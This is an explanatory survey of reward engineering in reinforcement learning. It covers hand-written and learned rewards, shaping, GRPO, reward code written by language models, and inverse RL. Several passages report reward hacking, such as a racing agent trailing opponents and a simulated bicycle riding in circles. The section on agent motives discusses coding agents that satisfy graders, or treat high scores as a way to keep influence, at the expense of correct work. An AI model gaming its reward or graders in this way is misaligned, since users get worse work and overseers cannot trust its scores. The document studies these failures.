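# Reward Engineering, Learned Reward Functions and the Future of Reinforcement Learning

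## What is a reward function, and who or what decides it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Researchers developed the method on control problems and games. AI companies now use it to turn language models into assistants and into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

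Someone has to specify the reward function, even in games, where the rules almost define it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other step, but its designers still had to choose a version of the rules that let a computer determine who had won.

Most work has no built-in score, so people have to supply the reward function. They can write a hand-written reward as rules or code. They can also collect judgements or demonstrations and train a model to predict how good a piece of behaviour is, which is called a learned reward or reward model. Reward engineering, a term Daniel Dewey coined, is the design of the whole process that produces reward, so that an agent that scores well also behaves as its designers intended. According to Mathewson, both hand-written and learned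 rewards come from humans, but which humans and what method they use vary.

### The reinforcement learning loop

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. Such an agent might have to fix a bug in a date library that rejects 29 February even in leap years.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for an agent of this kind. The state is everything the agent can see: the task description, plus each command so far and its output. An action is one response that calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a script. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible action given the state. Adding each action and its output to the current state gives the next state. The loop runs until the agent declares the job finished or reaches the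 step limit, which Huang and colleagues set at 20 when collecting training data and 50 when testing. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if the final code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

Rewards can also arrive along the way, so RL needs a total for the whole attempt. This total is the return, and it usually shrinks rewards that come late. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set as the objective the average return over the attempts the policy would make. For one attempt of $T$ steps, the return is

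$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifty steps adds about 0.6 to the return. In the simplest case, a chatbot gives one answer and gets one score, so there is a single step and the return is that score.

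The remaining piece is the update. The oldest version still in common use, REINFORCE, has the model make $N$ attempts at the same task and then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}\mid s_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, $s_0$ for the task and $a^{(i)}$ for attempt $i$. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make attempt $i$ more probable. It is multiplied by the attempt's reward, $R_i$, minus a baseline $b$, which can be the group's average reward. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the date bug and one passes. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the successful attempt more probable, with weight 0.75, and each failure less probable, with weight 0.25. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns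 nothing from the task. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main defect of all-or-nothing rewards on hard bugs.

### Reward, value, intention and what the agent ends up pursuing

Reward is a number that the training process computes after the agent has acted. A value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state. When the agent finds the faulty line in the date library, it has received no reward yet, but the value of its state has gone up because attempts that get this far tend to succeed. Training procedures often use such a prediction as the baseline $b$. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that the word "value" can be confusing, because writers on AI alignment also use it for a moral principle, and papers on human feedback use both senses without always making clear which is meant.

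The designer's intention is distinct from the reward function and need not appear anywhere in the code. Sony's engineers wanted an agent that would win races in the video game Gran Turismo, and they rewarded it for progress around the track. Mathewson recounts that the agent learned to stay behind an opponent that was fast enough, which earned plenty of progress reward with no risk of a crash. The engineers had to add a separate reward for overtaking. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

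A trained agent may also pursue something, and *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it need not be reward. In the update above, reward appears only as a multiplier on changes to the policy. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do so, and that computation was probably about trash. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with it. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures that care about food and friends.

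The point about the mechanism is sound. The further prediction that trained agents will mostly not seek reward is weaker, especially for language models, which are trained on a good deal of text about reward before RL begins. Turner says in the essay that he has not analysed that case.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The agent could earn full marks because it wants reward, because it wants some distant outcome and treats high scores as the way to keep its influence until then, or because it has a collection of habits that happen to satisfy the graders. An agent that cares only about correct code, as intended, can score lower than any of these because it will lose points wherever a test is wrong. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds motives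 that are very close to wanting reward but distinct from it, such as wanting each single action to receive strong reinforcement, and labels much of its own analysis speculation. None of this is a measurement of real agents, but it does show that a high score is poor evidence about motive.

### Where RL enters the making of a language model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. Preference fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL against a reward model fitted to those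 choices. In RL with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check, such as running a test suite or comparing the output with a known answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, while DeepSeek's training of R1 (January 2025) centred on large-scale RL. In 2026, several developers train many specialist models, partly with RL, and then train a single model to imitate them.

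The order of training matters for the bug because the agent can already write Python and has seen thousands of date libraries by the time RL starts. The RL update can only strengthen behavior the agent sometimes produces anyway, so the reward function determines which habits from pretraining and imitation become stronger.

### One bug fix, scored in three ways

Suppose the date library has 100 tests. Four of them check that it accepts 29 February in 1996, 2000, 2024 and 2028, and these fail until someone fixes the bug. The other 96 pass already. One of the 96 checks that the library refuses 29 February 1900, because century years are leap years only when 400 divides them. The agent makes these attempts:

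- It changes nothing.
- Patch A accepts 29 February in any year that four divides. This is one line long, and wrong about 1900.
- Patch B gets the rule right but also rewords the library's error messages, which breaks six old tests that compare the wording.
- Patch C gets the rule right and breaks nothing, but rewrites the whole module to do it.

| Attempt | Share of tests passed | All tests pass? | Checklist score |
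|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.96 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Patch A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Patch B | 0.94 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Patch C | 1.00 | 1 | 0.89 |

The share of tests passed is a hand-written reward, and it is verifiable because it can be computed by running the tests. But it ranks patch B, which repairs the bug, below doing nothing. Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in most of their training tasks, where the tests that guard existing behaviour far outnumber those that check the fix. They also found that many tests may cover one function while another gets a single test. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the unweighted share of tests passed, its performance soon collapsed. To correct the imbalance, they count tests that fail on exactly the same patches as one test, and give more weight to tests that more kinds of patch fail. The six error-message tests would then count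 as one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, the model solved 26.0% on the first try before training, 34.6% after training on the all-or-nothing reward, and 38.3% after training on the reweighted one.

For the checklist column, an AI judge marks each item as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight. Here, the items require the patch to accept 29 February in leap years (weight 3), treat century years correctly (3), leave unrelated behaviour alone (2) and edit no more than it needs to (1). The formula comes from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), who had one AI model explore the code and write the checklist, and another apply it. They used the scores to pick the best of sixteen patches, not to train a model. The scores mostly agreed with the tests. When a patch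 passed the tests but lost marks on the checklist, 54% of the failed items identified a substantive problem, typically a missed root cause or an untested edge case. The other 46% were of little use, often because they required one particular way of fixing the bug. These percentages are rough because an AI model also classified the failed items.

Patches A and B tie at 0.67 only because of the weights. If the third item's weight were 3 instead of 2, patch A would lead by 0.70 to 0.60. Examining the library doesn't show which weight is right.

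A reward model is instead trained on programmers' choices between pairs of patches, and it learns to give the preferred patch the higher score. The table has no column for a reward model because its scores depend on what the programmers saw. Many programmers who read only the code would pick patch A over patch C, because patch A is short and the century rule is easy to forget. Some of them would switch if they were shown that patch A accepts 29 February 1900.

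### Between written and learned

Engineered and learned rewards are the ends of a range, and most rewards for coding agents fall somewhere between them. Even the reweighted test score is partly learned, since its weights come from how the agent's own patches behave. The reward used by Huang and colleagues is nearer the middle. People wrote four criteria and weighted them equally, and an AI judge, which could also see the correct fix, used them to choose between possible next steps. The finished attempt entered the training data only if it passed the tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to read an attempt and predict whether it had resolved the bug. The labels were test results, so this reward is learned without using programmers' opinions directly.

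Designers often combine different kinds of reward deliberately. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and describes software as having competing goals (correctness, security, efficiency, readability) that are hard to reduce to a single number. It singles out a design that applies a learned preference score only after the code has passed its tests, so that good style cannot make up for a broken program.

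A learned reward function still has a designer, who decides whose preferences to collect. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on AI-written code from unpaid visitors reached through open-source communities and from fifteen volunteer experts. A team that maintains a bank's software might have voted differently. *Themis* (2026) makes some of its preference pairs without voters, by planting bugs in existing answers.

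Somebody also decides what the judges see. Zhuo and colleagues built their site so that voters could run the code, because people often misjudge a program they have only read. They then tested fifteen AI models as judges, and thirteen agreed with the human votes more often when they received the program's output as well as its code. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, but another model's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so extra evidence doesn't always help. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well judge better, but somebody will still have to decide what to show them.

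Fitting a reward model to people's answers also requires decisions. Voters on BigCodeArena could answer that two programs were equally good or that both were bad, but the ranking treats these answers alike and so loses the difference between them. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two patches' scores determines the probability that one is preferred to the other. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring patch a probability of about 73%. The mix of training data also matters, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards for RL, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that caused the collapse had often scored successful attempts low and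 failed ones high, which does little harm when only the top-scoring attempt is used but a great deal when every score affects an update.

For the date library, an argument about reward could be about capability, safety or whether RL will last. The capability question is whether agents fail on hard bugs because nobody can specify a good enough score, or for another reason, such as too little computing power or too few practice tasks. The safety concern is that an agent might fix every bug it meets in training and still learn, from flaws in the score, a habit of satisfying graders at the expense of users. That habit is worse in a more capable agent. As for whether RL will last, a developer who could get the same agent by imitation, or by some method not yet in use, would have no reward function to argue over but would still need some way to tell patch A from patch C.

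## How are reward functions written by hand?

The shortest reward function for the date bug returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse because most attempts receive nothing, and even a successful one receives nothing until the end. A dense reward also gives credit along the way, for instance for opening the right file or for each additional test that passes. With a sparse reward, the designer can specify exactly the result they want. Adding intermediate rewards gives the agent more to learn from, but those rewards depend on the designer's guesses about how to do the job, which can be wrong.

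*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems on small grid puzzles. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents given intermediate bonuses that a language model wrote and then revised succeeded 97.6% of the time. On LavaGap-S5, a puzzle with fewer steps, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no bonuses, 63.1% with bonuses that people had tuned by hand, and 38.2% with a language model's first-draft bonuses. Results on this puzzle varied a lot between runs, so only the drop to 38.2% means much.

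### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding bonuses to a task reward to speed up learning. In an early failure of the method, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

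An example with three states, Far, Near and Goal, is enough to reproduce the mistake. The agent starts in Far and can only move to Near. From Near it can move to Goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or go back to Far. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to Goal has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going back and forth forever has a return of 0.

If the designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, the best policy never reaches the goal. The direct route returns 3 + 0.9 × (10 + 3) = 14.7. Going back and forth earns the bonus on every second step, so it returns 3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), which is about 15.8.

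Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent collects the potential of the state it enters, slightly discounted, and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

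$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in this sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conditions for the last term to vanish. If episodes end, the potential of every final state should be zero. If they go on forever, the potential has to stay bounded so that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The bonuses then total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy because they all start from the same state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

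In the example, if the potential of Near is 3 and the other two potentials are zero, moving from Far to Near adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving Near in either direction subtracts 3.

| Route | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 per step towards the goal | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Goal | 9.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The agent still gets a reward of 2.7 for its first good move, long before it has seen the goal, but it can't accumulate reward by going in circles.

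Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the reward, can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know something extra about the task. The guarantee still holds if the designer changes the potential during training, as long as each bonus uses the potential at the time the agent left one state and the potential at the time it reached the next. Bahrpeyma warns that software breaks this condition if it stores old experience and later recomputes only half of the bonus.

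The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, or that training will find the best policy. For simple learning algorithms that keep a table of values, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. How much the bonus helps therefore depends on how good the designer's initial guess is. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value function, but a designer who already had that would have little need for training. In practice, people use a cruder potential, such as one based on the estimated number of steps left.

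### What experts write

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied RL to driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied the reward functions in ten of them closely, asking the researchers for missing details. They then drew up eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

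| Check | What a failure can look like in driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Ranking that people would reject | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Loophole an agent can learn | The car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward again |
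| Missing attribute | Nothing measures passenger comfort, so the car accelerates harshly |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until one algorithm drives well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor or the rule for ending an episode |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, including eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight separated the shaping bonus from the true reward or discussed whether the bonus changed the best policy, although the potential-based form of shaping had been published two decades earlier.

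The second check uses only arithmetic to compare the score of a car that stays parked with the score of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The team could work out both scores for nine of the ten papers. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

To measure tolerance for risk, the team found the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a reward function gives 100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. One completed trip then makes up for two crashes, and the car breaks even at one crash every 10 km. Moving the break-even point to one crash every million kilometres would take a penalty of about ten million. None of the nine reward functions had a break-even point close to that. Even the strictest would score driving above staying parked for a car that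 crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes matter less, but the gaps are so wide that neither point changes the result much.

Knox and colleagues discuss a reason to penalize crashes lightly. Early in training the agent drives badly, and if the penalty for each crash is ten million, it may correctly learn never to move. They suggest starting from a better driver, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both approaches keep the true reward fixed and treat any leniency as temporary.

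Some of the other checks require more than arithmetic. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but concluded that nobody can realistically check by hand whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward function, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the weights and repeated. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied what this process does to the reward. Their test task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only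 when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The team first trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions under different settings of a standard learning algorithm. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting was barely related to their ranking under another, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function scored more than seven times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm learn is therefore partly tuning it to that algorithm.

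Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with RL experience an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants could choose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings.

- 53% submitted a reward function that failed to express the task, in the sense that its best policy did worse than it should in at least one layout of the grid.
- 97% added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain sparse reward.
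- Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with some standard algorithm.

Most participants (83%) went wrong, or risked it, because they ranked the four situations by how good each seemed and assigned numbers to match. One chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. With these rewards, an agent can stand at the water, drink forever and collect 0.3 at every step while it stays hungry. RL adds rewards up over time, and overlooking this also sent the bicycle round in circles. Only 30% of participants said anything to suggest they had taken it into account.

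This was one toy task, and most of the participants were students with an hour to do it. Professionals with weeks might do better, but they seem to use the same method. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

### Verifiable rewards and group-relative scoring

RL with verifiable rewards mostly returns to sparse reward, because a test suite or proof checker usually scores only the finished attempt. Sparse reward works for language models because a pretrained model already solves some of its training tasks. It failed in the DoorKey puzzle, where the agent starts out moving at random. Checkers have flaws, as reward models do, but the designer has fewer weights to tune.

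A score of 0 or 1 still has to become an update. The update in the date-bug example subtracted the average score of the group of attempts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

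Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each pass gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these weights:

| Passes out of 8 | Weight on each pass | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
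| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore gets a large weight, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts get the same score, implementations set the weights to zero to avoid dividing by zero, and the model learns nothing. This happens often on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 92% of groups. The figure is 66% at a 5% success rate and 10% at a 25% success rate. Training therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

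Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, which matters when the reward is dense. In the date library example, the reward could be the share of tests passed. If four attempts change nothing and score 0.96, while four submit patch A, which handles 1900 incorrectly, and score 0.99, the weights are −1 and +1. These are the same weights as if four attempts had failed outright and four had fixed the bug, even though the scores differ by only three tests in a hundred.

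Potential-based shaping has no effect in this setting. If each attempt gets a single score for the whole attempt, the shaping bonus adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to all eight scores, and subtracting the mean removes it. It can help only methods that give credit to individual steps.

### Reward code written by language models

Tuning a reward by hand is slow, so researchers have used language models to do it. Eureka, a 2023 system, set the pattern for later systems. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model reads a task description and writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains an agent on each one, keeps the best, and gives statistics on each reward component to the language model so that it can write an improved batch. On standard walking and manipulation tasks, the resulting rewards matched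 or beat those written by experts.

Eureka's language model receives only numbers as feedback, and very different behaviours can produce similar numbers. Lee and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and gently push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there. Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks and has GPT-5 watch videos of the trained agent, score each subtask and explain what went wrong. The next version of the reward code addresses those problems. Across four humanoid tasks, the system's agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. GPT-4.1 graded how closely the agents followed the instructions, also from videos, and it may share blind spots with GPT-5 because both are OpenAI models.

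Other systems of 2026 changed how the search works. Eureka builds each batch on the best reward function from the previous one. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store every reward function in a tree, so that the search can return to an idea that looked weak at first or combine parts of several. They report better results than earlier systems on 17 control tasks. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) combine a tree of past experiments with video feedback. They note that a four-legged robot told to trot can earn plenty of reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs.

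On that trotting task, ROOT's agents scored 86.8% on a measure that combines survival, speed, smoothness and the timing of footfalls, against 79.6% for Eureka's. ROOT's advantage is less clear elsewhere. When the task was to crawl sideways like a crab, a video model rated ROOT's robot 4.44 out of 5, against 2.72 for the one trained with Text2Reward, another system from Eureka's generation. But Text2Reward scored higher, 65% to 48%, on a measure based on which feet touched the ground, and neither measure is obviously right. People comparing videos preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of pairings, which at the lower end is close to an even split.

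Wang and colleagues, whose puzzles opened this discussion, studied why rewards written by language models fail. They found two recurring faults. One, which they call reward flooding, is that bonuses accumulate at each step until an agent gets more reward from collecting them than from finishing the task. The other is that the code misinterprets the data it gets from the environment. To fix these faults, they train an agent briefly, test for warning signs such as high reward with few successes, and send the language model a diagnosis along with its old code. On KeyCorridor, another puzzle with a locked room, the success rate rose from 31.2% with a first draft to 86.7%, though it varied widely between runs.

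The diagnosis may not account for much of the improvement. Much of the gap closed when the model received the same list of common faults before writing its first draft. Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two puzzles with three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), giving every version the same instructions. None of the six differences between diagnosis and no diagnosis was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On DoorKey-8×8, almost all the variation in results came from which reward function the model happened to write, rather than from the training runs. It is therefore sensible to have the model write several reward functions and test each one. This is still trial and error, but faster than people can do it. The tests also need a measure of success other than the reward being tested, and a person has to choose that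 measure.

### Can one number express any goal?

All of these methods assume that the designer's goal can be expressed as a single number added up over time. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a full record of what the agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

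- *Completeness*: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: whoever prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

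Preferences that meet all four can be summed up by a utility, one number for each history. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility that the step brings about, but working it out might take a memory of everything that had happened before. RL normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same event $t$ in front of two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but may not otherwise change it. The utility then breaks up into rewards:

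$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t\cdot h$ is the history in which $t$ is followed by $h$. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind exist if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reached a similar result a little earlier in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and showed that the ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stricter condition.

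Everyday instructions can easily violate the fifth condition. A user might be glad for a coding agent to tidy a file, unless they had earlier told it to leave that file alone. The earlier request reverses the user's ranking of what the agent could do next, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid in either direction, where the state is the robot's position. If a reward function makes both directions optimal, then the clockwise and anticlockwise moves are both optimal at every square, so a robot that steps forward and back forever scores just as well as one that completes the circuit. No reward that depends on position alone can prevent this, because whether a move is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

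Such cases are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient procedure that, for a given task and finite environment, either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

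Adding the robot's last direction of travel to the state fixes the problem. Language-model agents mostly don't have this problem, since their state already includes any earlier request to leave a file alone. A reward computed from the whole transcript can take that request into account, but the rule for doing so is still difficult to write.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make a broader objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a response to *Reward is Enough*, in which David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising reward could give rise to every ability we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues think that real tasks involve several conflicting goals, and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one patch scores 1 for speed and 0 for readability, a second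 scores 0 for speed and 1 for readability, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third patch always gets 0.4 and one of the others always gets at least 0.5, so a designer who wants balance can't get it by adjusting the weights. Scoring each patch by the lower of its two scores would select the third patch. This lower score is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums more than against scalar reward.

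Strict priorities are harder to represent. If no gain in speed could justify any increase in the risk of injury, then no gamble is exactly as good as the safe option, so the continuity condition fails and no single number can represent the preference. Probably few people hold such a preference on reflection, because a car that obeyed it would never drive. Knox and colleagues' test of risk tolerance works only if people would still drive at some crash rate.

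Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent that learns about each goal separately can adapt almost at once when the designer's priorities change, while one trained only on the total reward has to learn again. They believe that maximising a single number makes unsafe behaviour more likely in a very capable system.

Completeness may be the hardest condition for reward designers to meet. Few could rank every pair of things an agent might do, and the participants in Booth and colleagues' study struggled to put consistent numbers on four situations. Knox and colleagues note that people find it hard to score whole drives consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two drives was better.

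## How is a reward function learned from human judgement?

A designer who can't write a reward function can still provide evidence about what it should be. People can demonstrate the task or pick the better of two attempts. They can also write down principles and have an AI model judge attempts against them. Each method needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to reward, and a procedure for inferring the reward from the behaviour.

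### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary RL by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave early algorithms for this, assuming that the expert demonstrating the behaviour acts optimally. The expert's action in every state must then have at least as high an expected return as any other action. If the learner knows how actions change the state, it can express this condition as a set of inequalities that the unknown rewards must satisfy.

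Far too many reward functions make the expert's policy optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that gave the expert's actions the largest total margin over the next-best ones. They capped the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin, and added a penalty that favours simple reward functions.

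Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and there may be no reward function that makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng instead described each state by a set of features and assumed that reward is a weighted sum of them. For a drive, the features might be miles of motorway and the number of left turns. A learner whose behaviour has the same average features as the expert's earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. But many policies can match the same averages.

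Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the expert's features. This distribution adds no preferences beyond those in the data. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is its feature totals, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm fits the weights by comparing the expert's feature totals with those the model predicts, and raising the weight of any feature whose total is higher for the expert than predicted.

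Suppose a driver has two routes home and takes the motorway on 8 days out of 10. With all weights at zero, the model predicts the motorway on 5 days out of 10, so training raises the weight on motorway driving until the model predicts 8. This happens when the motorway route's reward is about 1.39 higher than the other route's.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns, and tested the result on 7,403 trips they had held back. Given a start and a destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%, and the best competing IRL method scored 77.7%. The learned reward therefore captured a little about the drivers' preferences beyond saving time. The method is still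 standard, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it when no single reward function stands out.

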